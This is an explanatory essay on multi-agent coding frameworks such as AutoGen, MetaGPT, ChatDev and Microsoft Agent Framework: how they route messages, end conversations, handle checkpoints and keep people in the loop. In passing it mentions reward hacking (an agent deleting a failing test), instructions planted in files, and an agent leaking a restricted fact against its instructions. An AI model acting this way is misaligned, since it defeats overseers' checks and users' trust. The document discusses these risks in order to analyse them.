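# Multi-Agent Conversation and Orchestration Frameworks for Software Engineering: How They Work and What Is Not Known About Their Safety

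## Language-model agents and the reasons for using several

A multi-agent system for software engineering is a group of language-model programs, called agents, that work on one piece of software and pass each other messages or files. Developers usually build one with a framework, a software library that creates the agents, carries their messages and decides which of them acts next. The user's request may be a single sentence, such as "build a command-line to-do list with a due-date filter", which serves as a running example here. The result would be a small program that stores tasks, runs in a text terminal and can show only the tasks due by some date. One agent can attempt this alone, but since 2023 researchers, and later the makers of commercial products, have given such requests to teams of agents. Evidence that a team builds better software would not show that a person can still follow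 and stop what it does.

### One agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as running a shell command, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer with no tool call.

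In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's model, Claude, fixes some failing tests in four turns. It first runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports that all three pass. The to-do list would go the same way but take more turns. The model would write a file, add a few sample tasks, find that the filter crashes on a task with no date, edit the code and run it again.

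The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the whole conversation every time, and the prompt grows with each tool result. The context window limits that growth. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens (short chunks of text) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. A big file or long test log can use thousands of tokens. When a conversation nears the limit, the program compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. For example, the summary could omit a user's opening instruction to "leave my old tasks.txt alone".

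### From one agent to several

Researchers began connecting agents in earnest in 2023. In March, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two chat models, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. In July, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) linked such pairs in a sequence of design, coding and testing dialogues. In August, *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gave agents the job titles and required documents of a software company, and *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general framework for conversations among agents, tools and people. By 2026, coding products had built-in support for teams of agents. OpenAI made subagents, helpers that a main agent starts for a particular task, generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, noted that coding agents by then widely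 supported the pattern. The app developer Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, recounts that Codex threads also became able to start and message other threads that summer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has "agent teams", which Anthropic still labelled experimental and left off by default in October 2026.

The agents in these systems look like a staff of specialists. Usually they are one model. What makes a programmer of one copy and a tester of another is the role prompt, a standing text that the framework places ahead of the conversation. The template that Li and colleagues wrote names the model's role and its partner's, and adds "Never flip roles!", because in early trials agents had swapped roles, repeated instructions back and fallen into endless loops of messages. Hong and colleagues give each agent a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. In ChatDev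 every subtask is a dialogue between an instructor I and an assistant A, and Qian and colleagues write their construction like this:

I = ρ(LLM, P_I),  A = ρ(LLM, P_A)

P_I and P_A are the two role prompts, and ρ is the step that assigns a prompt to the model as its system message. Both roles use the same large language model (LLM).

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) gives a more general definition. An agent is a triple (b, p, τ), where b is a base model, p is a system prompt and τ is a set of tools. A team is a directed graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges represent the messages and control that pass between them. The paper calls a team homogeneous if all its agents use the same base model, and observes that most existing systems are homogeneous.

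They then prove that one agent can stand in for such a team. A single conversation that swaps in each role's prompt at its turn produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would if tools give the same result for the same input, the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and tool results, and the model's sampling is deterministic or uses the same random numbers. This is because both set-ups send the same model the same prompt and history at each step. Xu and colleagues also found that the single agent could match the homogeneous teams in experiments on seven benchmarks spanning coding, mathematics, question answering and planning.

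But the proof applies only when every role works from the same history. A tester that receives the finished code without the programmer's reasoning has a different input, so the equivalence no longer holds. If a team made from one model does better work than a single agent, the separation of contexts is therefore the first possible cause to check.

### Why developers split the work

In 2023, much of the case for using teams of agents was an analogy with human software projects. Qian and colleagues pointed out that those projects need architects, programmers and testers, so they gave agents the same roles. Wu and colleagues also noted that models can use feedback, that one model shows different abilities under different prompts, and that models can solve complex tasks in smaller pieces. The makers of the 2026 products rely more on arguments about time and context. Together, these developers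 make three claims that experiments could disprove: teams are faster, separate contexts keep each agent on its task, and a second agent catches the first one's mistakes.

Speed is the easiest benefit to test. A tester can give the same job to one agent and to several at once, time both, and count the tokens, since every extra agent makes its own model calls. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploration and tests, and taking more care when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict. Anthropic likewise advises against agent teams for sequential work, edits to the same file and jobs with many dependencies. The to-do list therefore looks like a poor candidate, because its storage, commands and filter all depend on one date format, and the whole program might fit in one file.

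The argument for separate contexts is that a long conversation fills up with clutter. OpenAI uses the term "context pollution" for useful information buried under logs and notes, and "context rot" for the drop in performance as less relevant material piles up. A subagent can read a long test log and return a few lines, so that the main agent's context grows only by those lines. Osmani gives the developer's view in *Claude Code Swarms* that the testing agent should have testing in its context and not three hours of planning talk. ChatDev did something similar in 2023, when context windows were small, by passing only the solution from each phase to the next.

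The drawback is that a worker lacks any information left out of its context. Claude Code's agent teams do not pass the lead's conversation to the teammates, so if the user told the lead that overdue tasks should always appear, the agent writing the filter receives that requirement only if the lead repeats it. A fair test would run the same model on the same job with one long context and with several short ones, using the same total number of tokens, and count how many requirements each arrangement lost.

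The claim that agents can check each other's work independently matters most for safety. Hong and colleagues wanted agents to verify intermediate results because naive chains of models had produced "cascading hallucinations", in which one invention leads to the next. In an early test, Wu and colleagues had one agent write code and another, the Safeguard, judge whether it was safe to run. They compared this system with a single agent that did both, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate checker raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are long out of date, and the stronger one gained less from a separate checker, so the size of the effect with current models is unknown. A separate context keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but it does not make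 the reviewer fully independent, because two agents using the same model may well have the same blind spots.

A broader comparison gives little support to the idea that more agents generally help. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent designs, including versions of AutoGen and CAMEL, against a single agent on ten benchmarks. All of them used the same model (GPT-4.1), tool interface and scoring, with three runs each. Five of the six got fewer answers right overall than the single agent. The exception, EvoAgent, scored about three percentage points higher than the single agent and used 1.27 times as many tokens. Discussion could also make answers worse. In one run of ChatEval, where several roles comment before the system gives its output, 36 of 371 answers to school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong between the first and final versions,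 while 6 changed from wrong to right. Most of these benchmarks consist of short questions and small functions, so the results don't show how a 2026 product would handle the to-do list.

### Topology, reliability and oversight

Topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. ChatDev's phases form a chain. When subagents report only to a main agent, they form a star with the main agent at the centre. In Claude Code's agent teams, any teammate can message any other. Five agents have four links in a star and ten if every agent can message every other. The topology affects how mistakes can spread. If the designer at the start of a chain picks a bad date format, every later agent inherits it. In a star, the central agent may notice a worker's mistake before passing it on, but its own mistakes can reach every worker.

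Reliability means that a system consistently produces software that does what the user asked. The match between request and software is hard to measure. Qian and colleagues scored ChatDev on the share of its programs that had no placeholder code, the share that compiled and ran, and the similarity between numerical encodings of the request and the code. They chose these measures because writing test cases for whole applications is often impractical. A to-do app could score well on all three and still hide the tasks due today. The request also leaves questions open, such as whether a date filter should ever show tasks with no date, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct. Consistency matters because the same system can succeed on an input in one run and fail on it in another. Wu and colleagues gave AutoGen two hard mathematics problems three times each, and it solved one in all three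 attempts and the other in two.

Oversight means that a person can see, understand and stop what the system does. A product can offer some of these without the others. In Claude Code, a user who is watching can open a teammate's transcript and stop the teammate with a keystroke. Understanding is harder to provide. When Codex compacts a conversation, part of what it carries forward is an opaque encrypted item, according to Bolin, so a person cannot inspect everything the model goes on to use. The volume of work can also make oversight harder. Groth reports that in two weeks his agents made more commits (saved changes) to one of his apps than he had in five years, and that he is now the bottleneck.

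### What AutoGen's authors left open in 2023

Wu and colleagues anticipated much of this in an appendix on future work, where they named the safety problems they expected to matter as agent teams grew. Cascading failures are errors that one agent passes to the next, which builds on them. For example, a wrong date format in the design leads to wrong code, and then to a test that expects the wrong date. The appendix doesn't define exploitation, but the most natural reading is that an outsider uses the system for their own ends, for instance by planting an instruction in a file that an agent will read. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure of success without doing the job, as when an agent deletes the test that its due-date filter keeps failing. Undesired behaviour is the broadest category and covers anything the agents do that nobody wanted. In their ethics statement, they also point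 to the risk of letting agents change the world outside the conversation, for example by installing packages.

The list also includes effective human oversight. AutoGen could already bring a person into the conversation, but developers still had to work out how much human involvement an application needed and when.

The remaining problem is complexity. Wu and colleagues wrote that workflows may become difficult to log and adjust as they grow, and that without tools to track and debug them the result could be "incomprehensible, unintelligible chatter among agents". Complexity makes the other problems worse, because a developer who cannot reconstruct which agent chose the date format, and from what input, has no good way to tell an accidental error from a planted instruction.

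## Agents that work by conversation: AutoGen and its successors

In AutoGen, a developer defines some agents, sets rules for how each of them replies, and starts the exchange with a first message. This simple mechanism produces the agent chatter that worried Wu and colleagues, who call the approach conversation programming. It has two parts, computation and control flow. Computation is whatever an agent does to produce its reply, and control flow is the order in which agents reply and the conditions under which they do. In AutoGen, both depend on the conversation so far.

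### The automatic reply

AutoGen's basic unit is the conversable agent, an object that has a role, can receive and reply to messages, and keeps its own record of the exchange. Its replies can come from a language model, a tool such as a code runner, a person, or a mix of these. An "agent" in AutoGen therefore need not have a language model, which matters for AutoGen's test results.

When a conversable agent receives a message, it calls a function named generate_reply and returns the result to the sender. The sender is a conversable agent too, so it does the same, and the exchange continues until a termination condition holds. With no person involved, each agent runs these steps:

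```
on receiving message m from sender s:
    add m to the history with s
    if is_termination_msg(m)
       or auto_replies[s] >= max_consecutive_auto_reply:
        stop
    reply = generate_reply(history with s)
    auto_replies[s] = auto_replies[s] + 1
    send reply to s            # s now runs the same steps
```

AG2 is an open-source project that grew out of the original AutoGen code. AG2's *Ending a chat* specifies that the check comes before the reply. A developer can also limit the number of round trips when starting a conversation.

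Most simple applications use two ready-made agents. The AssistantAgent uses a language model to write code but doesn't run it. The UserProxyAgent stands in for the user and can ask a person for input or run code. Its language model is off by default. According to AG2's *Multi-agent Conversation Framework*, the proxy runs code automatically whenever it finds a runnable block in a message and the person has typed nothing.

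The setting human_input_mode determines when the person gets a turn. The human step sits in front of the automatic reply, and AG2 defines three modes:

- NEVER: the agent never asks, and the termination conditions alone end the chat.
- TERMINATE: the agent asks only when a termination condition holds. If the person replies, the chat continues and the count of automatic replies goes back to zero.
- ALWAYS: the agent asks at every message. The person can answer, end the chat, or skip and let the automatic reply go ahead. The limit on automatic replies no longer applies.

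A user might not realize that skipping a message that contains code runs the code, because running it is the automatic reply. A person who presses Enter without reading has in effect approved the code. Wu and colleagues advise developers to begin with ALWAYS, even for applications meant to run on their own, and to consider NEVER once small-scale success has made them confident. But a few successful runs are weak evidence about rare mistakes, which may well include destructive commands.

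### Control by prompt and control by code

Developers can steer the conversation with English prompts or Python code. The assistant's default prompt instructs the model to correct its code when the output shows an error, to format its answers so that other agents can process them, and to reply "TERMINATE" when the whole task is complete. Python code sets the reply limits, the termination test and the conditions for running tools. Developers can also combine the two. A model can request a function call that starts a conversation with another agent, and a Python reply function can query a model.

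A rule is more reliable in Python code, which applies it every time the relevant line runs, than in a prompt, which a model may ignore. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models do not follow all instructions perfectly, and their chess application is a small example. Two player agents sent their moves to a board agent, which used a model to translate each move into standard notation and then checked whether it was legal. When the researchers removed the board agent and instead told both players to make only legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game.

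Developers still write control logic as prose. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Dimensional Reduced-Order Model Planning* (2026) describes an engineering system built on a later version of AutoGen's group chat, with a model as manager. The manager's prompt has seven rules. Most take the form "if this item exists and that one is missing, select this agent", and the last is to output "TERMINATE" once a final evaluation confirms sufficient evidence. Most of these rules could be a few lines of Python if the program stored the state of the work in named fields. As a prompt, they depend on the model reading that state correctly from the conversation each time.

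### The to-do list in a two-agent chat

Suppose a user gives the to-do request to an assistant and a user proxy, with the proxy in TERMINATE mode. The proxy sends the request to the assistant in the first message. The assistant replies with a Python file and a few lines that add sample tasks and apply the filter. The proxy finds the code and runs it, but the filter crashes on a task with no date, so the proxy returns the error output in the third message. The assistant sends a corrected file in the fourth. In the fifth, the proxy reports that the code ran and includes the filtered list. The assistant replies "TERMINATE" in the sixth.

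The proxy now prompts the user for the first time, after the code has already run twice. If the list lacks the overdue tasks the user wanted, the user can type a reply saying so, and the exchange resumes. To limit possible damage, AG2's guide has the code run in Docker, software that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

### Group chat

AutoGen offers group chat for more than two agents. A manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply, and broadcasts it to all the others. The manager is also a conversable agent, and this loop is a reply function registered with it.

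By default, a language model chooses the next speaker. Microsoft also lists options in which the user chooses, the program picks at random or cycles through the agents in a fixed order, or a Python function decides. If the model names several agents or none, the manager queries it again, up to a limit that the developer can set in AG2.

The to-do request could go to a group of four agents: a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. The proxy sends the request to the manager, which copies it to the other members. The manager then gives a model the transcript and the list of roles, and the model picks the engineer to speak next. The engineer's code goes to everyone. The model then picks the critic, which points out that the filter will fail on tasks with no date. The engineer gets another turn and sends a corrected file. The code executor runs it and posts the output, and the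 critic ends the conversation with "TERMINATE". The group exchanges six messages, as the pair did, but also needs five model calls to choose the speakers.

This order can vary. If the model selects the code executor right after the engineer's first message, the code runs before anyone has reviewed it. A developer can prevent this by giving AutoGen a graph of permitted transitions that doesn't let the executor directly follow the engineer.

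### What the 2023 tests compared

AutoGen's headline result came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On the 5,000 test problems, an assistant and a user proxy using GPT-4 got 69.48% right, against 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. Besides conversing, the AutoGen pair could run Python, with the algebra library sympy already installed, while GPT-4 alone ran no code. The pair could also try again, since the assistant's prompt told it to fix its code after an error. Either difference could account for much of the 14-point gap, which Wu and colleagues presented as evidence for their framework.

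More basically, the user proxy has no language model of its own. The winning system was one model in a loop with a code runner, so by the usual definition it was a single agent. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 did better mathematics with a Python interpreter and feedback, but almost none that two models do better than one. A controlled test would give a single agent the same interpreter and the same number of attempts. The paper's closest comparison, on 120 of the hardest problems, used a ready-made single agent from LangChain, another software library. That agent also used GPT-4 and could run Python, but it did worse than plain GPT-4, while AutoGen did better, so access to Python was not enough by itself. However, the LangChain agent used its own default prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether AutoGen's lead came from the conversation between agents or from better instructions.

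A second result, on a set of simulated household tasks in text called ALFWorld, has a similar weakness. An assistant and an executor using GPT-3.5-turbo completed 54% of 134 tasks on average, the same as ReAct, an earlier single-agent method. Adding a third agent raised this to 69%. This agent supplied common-sense facts, such as that one must find and take an object before examining it. It did so at the start and whenever the assistant repeated an action three times in a row. The researchers chose these facts by studying failed attempts. The gain may therefore come from the facts and their timing rather than from the extra agent, since a few lines of Python could have inserted the same text into a single agent's prompt.

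### Where the design can break

Wu and colleagues also ran a pilot on 12 tasks they wrote themselves. It compared a two-agent chat with two versions of a four-agent group chat, which differed only in how the manager's prompt asked the model to choose a speaker. One version used role play, and the other listed the roles, the history and the next speaker's task in a single prompt. Each cell below gives the GPT-3.5-turbo result first and the GPT-4 result second.

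| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 12 | Average model calls | Termination failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | 8, 9 | 9.9, 6.8 | 9, 3 |
| Group chat, role-play selection | 9, 11 | 5.3, 4.5 | 0, 0 |
| Group chat, task-based selection | 7, 8 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

With GPT-4, the agents solved 11 of the 12 tasks under one wording of the speaker-selection prompt and 8 under another, so the wording determined whether they did better or worse than the two-agent chat. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result makes speaker selection a plausible point of failure, and a later test also suggests this. In *Situating AI Agents in their World* (2025), AutoGen agents each kept a version of the same information about a disease, and medical staff asked for a change to the disease's incubation period. The model that chose which agent should handle the request sometimes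 picked a suitable one, such as the medical agent, but frequently did not.

The table also shows that a text-based stopping rule can work badly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two-agent chat solved 8 of the 12 tasks but failed to terminate properly on 9, so it solved at least 5 tasks without terminating properly. In one example in the paper, the two agents end up repeating themselves.

A conversation can also end too early, because the termination test usually looks for a word anywhere in a message. Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* uses a check for "good bye", and the AG2 tutorial has a number-guessing game that ends when a message contains "53". The question "Is it higher than 53?" would also end that game. In the to-do chat, an assistant that writes "I will reply TERMINATE once the filter works" would stop the run with the filter still broken. Even a correct match shows only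 that a model wrote the word, because the basic mechanism does not check that the program meets the request. The caps on turns and replies guarantee that the conversation ends, but they can end it in the middle of a repair.

Group chat also requires more reading with each turn, because every participant reads the whole shared transcript. If each message has L tokens, the participant writing message k first reads (k − 1)L tokens, so a chat of n messages requires reading Ln(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 45L tokens for ten messages and 190L for twenty. If a model selects the speakers, it also reads the transcript before each turn, which roughly doubles the total.

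The shared transcript also removes the separation of contexts that might make a team of agents useful. The critic reads the engineer's explanation along with the code, and an instruction hidden in one file can reach every agent once any participant quotes it. Confidentiality then depends on agents following their prompts. In the disease experiment, the agent responsible for public information once released the new incubation period although its instructions prohibited this. AutoGen doesn't require such sharing. In the chess application, neither player could see the other's exchange with the board agent, and the Writer and Safeguard agents also kept separate histories.

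The last weakness, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage, is that the conversation in the basic design proceeds "without any extra control plane", meaning that no separate module directs it. This makes agents easy to add and replace, but the order of events depends on the reply functions and prompts of all the agents together, so a developer can't find it in one place. There is also no natural place to enforce review before execution or to save the state of the whole team. Group chat adds a manager, but if a model makes the manager's decisions, the order of work still depends on what that model writes.

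### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026, after a first release in October 2025. It replaces both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library for building on language models. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft promised when the preview came out that AutoGen would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. The front page of Wu and colleagues' code repository now carries a notice that AutoGen is "community managed going forward", so it is less clear who would fix a security flaw.

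The main change is that a developer can write the control flow as a directed graph, called a workflow. Its nodes are executors, which can be agents, ordinary functions or smaller workflows, and its edges carry messages between them. AutoGen already had an experimental graph feature, but its edges only determined which agent acted next, and every message still went to every agent. According to Microsoft's migration guide, a message in the new framework travels only along the edges the developer defined.

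For the to-do list, the edges could run from the engineer to the critic and from the critic to the code executor. Because no edge runs directly from the engineer to the executor, the critic must handle the code before it reaches the executor. The order no longer depends on a model choosing the next speaker, and a person can read the whole flow in one place. The agents also no longer share a transcript. The critic receives only what its incoming edge carries, so the engineer's node could pass on the code without the reasoning.

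Routing is also typed, so each executor declares the types of data it accepts and sends. According to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*, the framework checks before a run that connected executors have compatible types and that every executor can be reached from the starting point. A developer could require the critic to return a yes-or-no field and have the next step test that field instead of searching the critic's prose for a word. The type check catches a missing verdict but does not test whether the verdict is correct.

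A workflow runs in rounds called supersteps. In each one, the framework collects the waiting messages, routes them, runs all the receiving executors at once, and waits for all of them to finish. One slow executor therefore delays all the others, but in return Microsoft promises that the same input always leads to the same order of execution. This promise covers only the scheduling, so models can still write different text on different runs. If a branch depends on that text, the path through the graph may also differ.

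The framework can save a checkpoint during the pause at the end of each superstep. According to Microsoft, a checkpoint contains the state of the executors, the messages waiting for the next superstep, shared data, and any requests that still need an answer. It includes a custom executor's state only if the executor supplies a function for saving it. Checkpoints let a developer resume a long run after a crash, or go back to the point before a bad decision, which AutoGen's ready-made teams could not do without extra code. They restore only the workflow, so if an agent has overwritten the user's old tasks.txt, going back a step won't recover the file. Checkpoints also need protection, because anyone who can alter a stored one can alter what the agents resume with. Microsoft warns developers never to load one from an untrusted source.

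In an approval step, an executor sends a request for outside input, and the workflow pauses until an answer arrives. In Microsoft's sample code, a person sees an agent's draft and types "approved" to release it, while any other answer is treated as a call for revision. If the person does nothing, the draft is not released, whereas in AutoGen's ALWAYS mode skipping the prompt lets the code run. Checkpoints include unanswered requests, so a person can still answer them after a restart.

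The position of the approval step also matters, because an agent's whole loop of tool calls can run inside a single node. If the engineer agent can run shell commands, an approval step after its node only covers the results of commands that have already taken effect. To control each command before it runs, a developer can add middleware, which is code that runs around each tool call. One of Microsoft's samples blocks any call whose arguments contain the word "password".

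Agent Framework also keeps group chat, so how many of the old weak points disappear depends on the pattern a developer picks. In group chat, either a Python function or an agent can choose the speakers, and all participants still see the full history because the orchestrator broadcasts each reply. In one of Microsoft's examples, the chat ends when the reviewer's message contains "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also end it. Hard limits on the number of turns remain the fallback, as in AutoGen.

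The magentic pattern gives a model even more control. A manager agent writes a plan, assigns the parts to specialists, checks progress after each round, and replans when the work stalls. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), which announced the stable Python version of these patterns in July, says, "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." The developer sets the limits, which in the accompanying example are ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Microsoft suggests the sequential or concurrent pattern instead for workflows that should stay deterministic.

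## Agents that follow a company procedure: MetaGPT

MetaGPT has a built-in team organisation, whereas AutoGen leaves the organisation to the developer, and in a group chat often to a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, draws the same contrast. MetaGPT's agents play the staff of a small software company. They work one after another and hand over written documents instead of chatting.

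Hong and colleagues call this meta-programming, by which they mean "programming to program". The developer writes a procedure that agents follow to write the to-do list, and the same procedure works for a snake game or a customer database. They contrast meta-programming with "learning to learn", in which a system improves its own way of learning. MetaGPT's basic version learns nothing from one project to the next, although an appendix describes an early attempt to let agents revise parts of their own prompts between projects.

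The procedure is a standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed sequence of roles and required documents copied from human companies. Hong and colleagues summarize this as "Code = SOP(Team)". To encode an SOP, a developer writes prompts that specify what each role produces and code that sets the order of work. *MultiAgent 101*, a tutorial from DeepWisdom, the Chinese company behind MetaGPT, shows both in a team of coder, tester and reviewer. The coder's prompt asks for a Python function and two test cases with "NO other texts", so that a program can extract the code from the reply. A line of Python then makes the tester wait for the coder's output, so the order of work, unlike the form of each document, does not depend on a model following its prompt.

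### Five roles and their documents

Suppose a user types the usual request, "build a command-line to-do list with a due-date filter". Five agents handle it in turn. The samples below are invented, but they are modeled on the kinds of document in Hong and colleagues' appendix.

The Product Manager goes first and can search the web. It writes a product requirements document (PRD) with goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a pool of requirements. Even a small to-do list gets a comparison with rival apps. The useful part might look like this:

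```
Goal:          a quick to-do list for the terminal
User story:    As a user, I want to filter by due date,
               so that I can see what to do today
Requirements:  add a task, with or without a due date
               list the tasks due on a given date
```

The Architect turns the PRD into a system design. It picks the libraries, lists the files, defines the data structures and interfaces, and diagrams the order in which the parts of the program call each other.

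```
Files:         store.py, main.py
Data:          Task(title, due, done)    # due may be empty
Interface:     due_on(tasks, day) -> list of Task
Call flow:     main -> load -> due_on -> print
Unclear:       nothing
```

The Project Manager divides the design into a task list, in which each code file becomes a separate job for an Engineer.

```
1. store.py    define Task, load, save and due_on
2. main.py     read commands and print results (needs store.py)
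```

The Engineer writes the files. Hong and colleagues argue that this agent needs only basic programming skill because the design already specifies the file structure and function definitions.

```
def due_on(tasks, day):
    return [t for t in tasks if t.due == day]
```

The QA (quality assurance) Engineer receives the code, writes unit tests for it, and looks for bugs to fix. Unit tests are small programs that check one function at a time.

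```
def test_due_on():
    rent = Task("pay rent", date(2026, 12, 4), False)
    call = Task("call Ana", date(2026, 12, 5), False)
    assert due_on([rent, call], date(2026, 12, 5)) == [call]
```

The test passes, and the user gets a working program.

### The message pool

The agents publish these documents to a shared message pool instead of sending them to each other directly, and each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs. The Architect reads PRDs but can ignore test reports. The Engineer often needs the PRD as well as the design, and with a pool the Product Manager doesn't have to send the PRD to the Architect and the Engineer separately.

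Each message carries the name of the action that produced it, such as "write code", and each role watches for particular actions. DeepWisdom describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Observe: the role checks the pool for a new message from an action that it watches.
2. Think: it chooses one of the actions it can perform.
3. Act: it runs that action, usually by putting the relevant messages into a prompt and querying the model.
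4. Publish: it posts the result to the pool, where it may trigger the next role.

Hong and colleagues add that an agent acts only once it has received everything its work depends on. The Architect, for example, can't design anything until a PRD exists. No model can skip a step, unlike in an AutoGen group chat, where the model that picks the speakers can.

The tutorial describes a looser rule, in which one message from any watched action is enough to start a role. As an exercise, it suggests making the tester watch both the coder and the reviewer, creating a loop in which the tester writes new tests after each review. If the tester had to wait for both inputs, it would never start, because the reviewer needs tests to review. A developer whose agent needs two documents should therefore check which rule applies.

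Subscriptions keep irrelevant text out of an agent's context, which avoids much of the repeated reading in a group chat. They don't keep anything secret, because any agent can retrieve any message from the pool. Any mistake in a document also reaches every agent that subscribes to it.

### Executable feedback

In the first version of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues attributed this to hallucination and added a step they call executable feedback. The Engineer writes code from the PRD and the design, then writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the Engineer compares the error with the PRD, the design, the code files and its own earlier attempts, repairs the code and tries again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

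This loop is much like the one between AutoGen's assistant and user proxy, but it runs inside a single role. Because the loop is capped, it can end with the code still broken. The Engineer also writes both the code and the tests, so it can put the same misunderstanding into both.

A separate QA Engineer might help, but the test file printed in the appendix isn't encouraging. It is meant to test a colour-picker class, but the line that should import the class is commented out, so the file as printed would crash before testing anything. One of its two tests sets the colour directly in the program instead of using the button a user would click.

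### ChatDev's dialogues

ChatDev also imitates a company, with a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, but its agents work through each phase by talking in pairs. Qian and colleagues split the design, coding and testing phases into five subtasks, each with its own instructor and assistant. Each pair stops when the two agents agree, when two rounds of changes leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds.

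Hong and colleagues compare this kind of conversation to the telephone game, in which a message gets more distorted each time somebody repeats it. They also worry that agents will waste time on small talk, and give an invented example of the Architect asking the Product Manager about lunch.

But a dialogue lets an agent ask a question back, which MetaGPT's sequence of documents doesn't allow. Qian and colleagues encourage this with a method they call communicative dehallucination: before answering, the assistant swaps roles and asks the instructor for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library. When they removed it, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 84%, and the share without placeholder code from 56% to 47%. In the to-do project, the programmer could ask whether the filter should include overdue tasks. But the instructor is another copy of the model and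 has no more information about what the user wants, so its answer can make the instruction more specific and still be wrong.

ChatDev's maintainers have since moved away from the fixed company structure. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* presents it as a general platform where users assemble their own teams of agents without writing code. DeepWisdom kept the company idea and turned it into a product, first called MGX and now Atoms. According to The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026), its agents include a team leader, a data analyst and a researcher, as well as the familiar product manager, architect and engineer.

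### What MetaGPT scored in 2023

Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and 87.7% of MBPP, a set of 427 basic ones, counting only the first answer. They presented both as the best results so far. *Meta-Agent* (2026) has since reported higher scores, 99.4% on HumanEval and 89.6% on MBPP, for a generated workflow using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small GPT-4o-mini got 96.0% on HumanEval in the same set-up.

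To test whole programs, Hong and colleagues wrote 70 tasks, called SoftwareDev. People graded how well each program ran, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (flawlessly), and counted the manual corrections it needed, each of up to about three lines.

| Average per task | ChatDev | MetaGPT without executable feedback | MetaGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executability, 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
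| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev. Hong and colleagues prefer to divide tokens by lines of code, which makes MetaGPT look twice as efficient (124.3 tokens per line versus 248.9). That measure favors long programs, although two of the tasks asked for concise ones.

The comparison also covers only seven of the 70 tasks: five simple games, a spreadsheet viewer and a customer database. In a second table, the grades for those seven average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev. The first table's averages of 3.75 and 2.25 can't come from seven whole-number grades, so the two tables must differ in their tasks, runs or grading. MetaGPT without executable feedback averaged 3.36 on all 70 tasks and 3.67 in the smaller comparison.

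The grading is also hard to check. The full prompt for one task is "Create a snake game", so the grader has to decide what counts as flawless. In *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise SoftwareDev for its vague requirements and its reliance on human ratings. In their own automated tests, MetaGPT met at most about 5% of the requirements.

Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, got the opposite ranking. In their tests, 88% of ChatDev's programs compiled and ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. They used different tasks and ran every system on GPT-3.5. The weaker model may explain part of the reversal, since MetaGPT's executability score fell from 3.8 to 2.8 when Hong and colleagues switched five tasks from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Still, each framework scored higher on the benchmark its own developers had built, so neither ranking is settled.

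### Roles or running the code?

To find out what the roles contribute, Hong and colleagues removed some of them and ran the rest on two tasks.

| Agents | Executability | Manual corrections | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.915 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.059 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.204 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.251 |
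| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.385 |

Using the full team instead of the Engineer alone raised the cost by 51% and improved the result from total failure to a perfect score. With two tasks, however, changing one grade by one point moves the average by half a point. The flawless programs also needed an average of 2.5 corrections each, which is odd unless people graded them after the corrections.

A larger problem is that each added role also adds a document, and the table has no row for a single agent that writes the requirements, design and task list itself before coding. Such an agent might do just as well, because Xu and colleagues found that one agent could match teams built from the same model.

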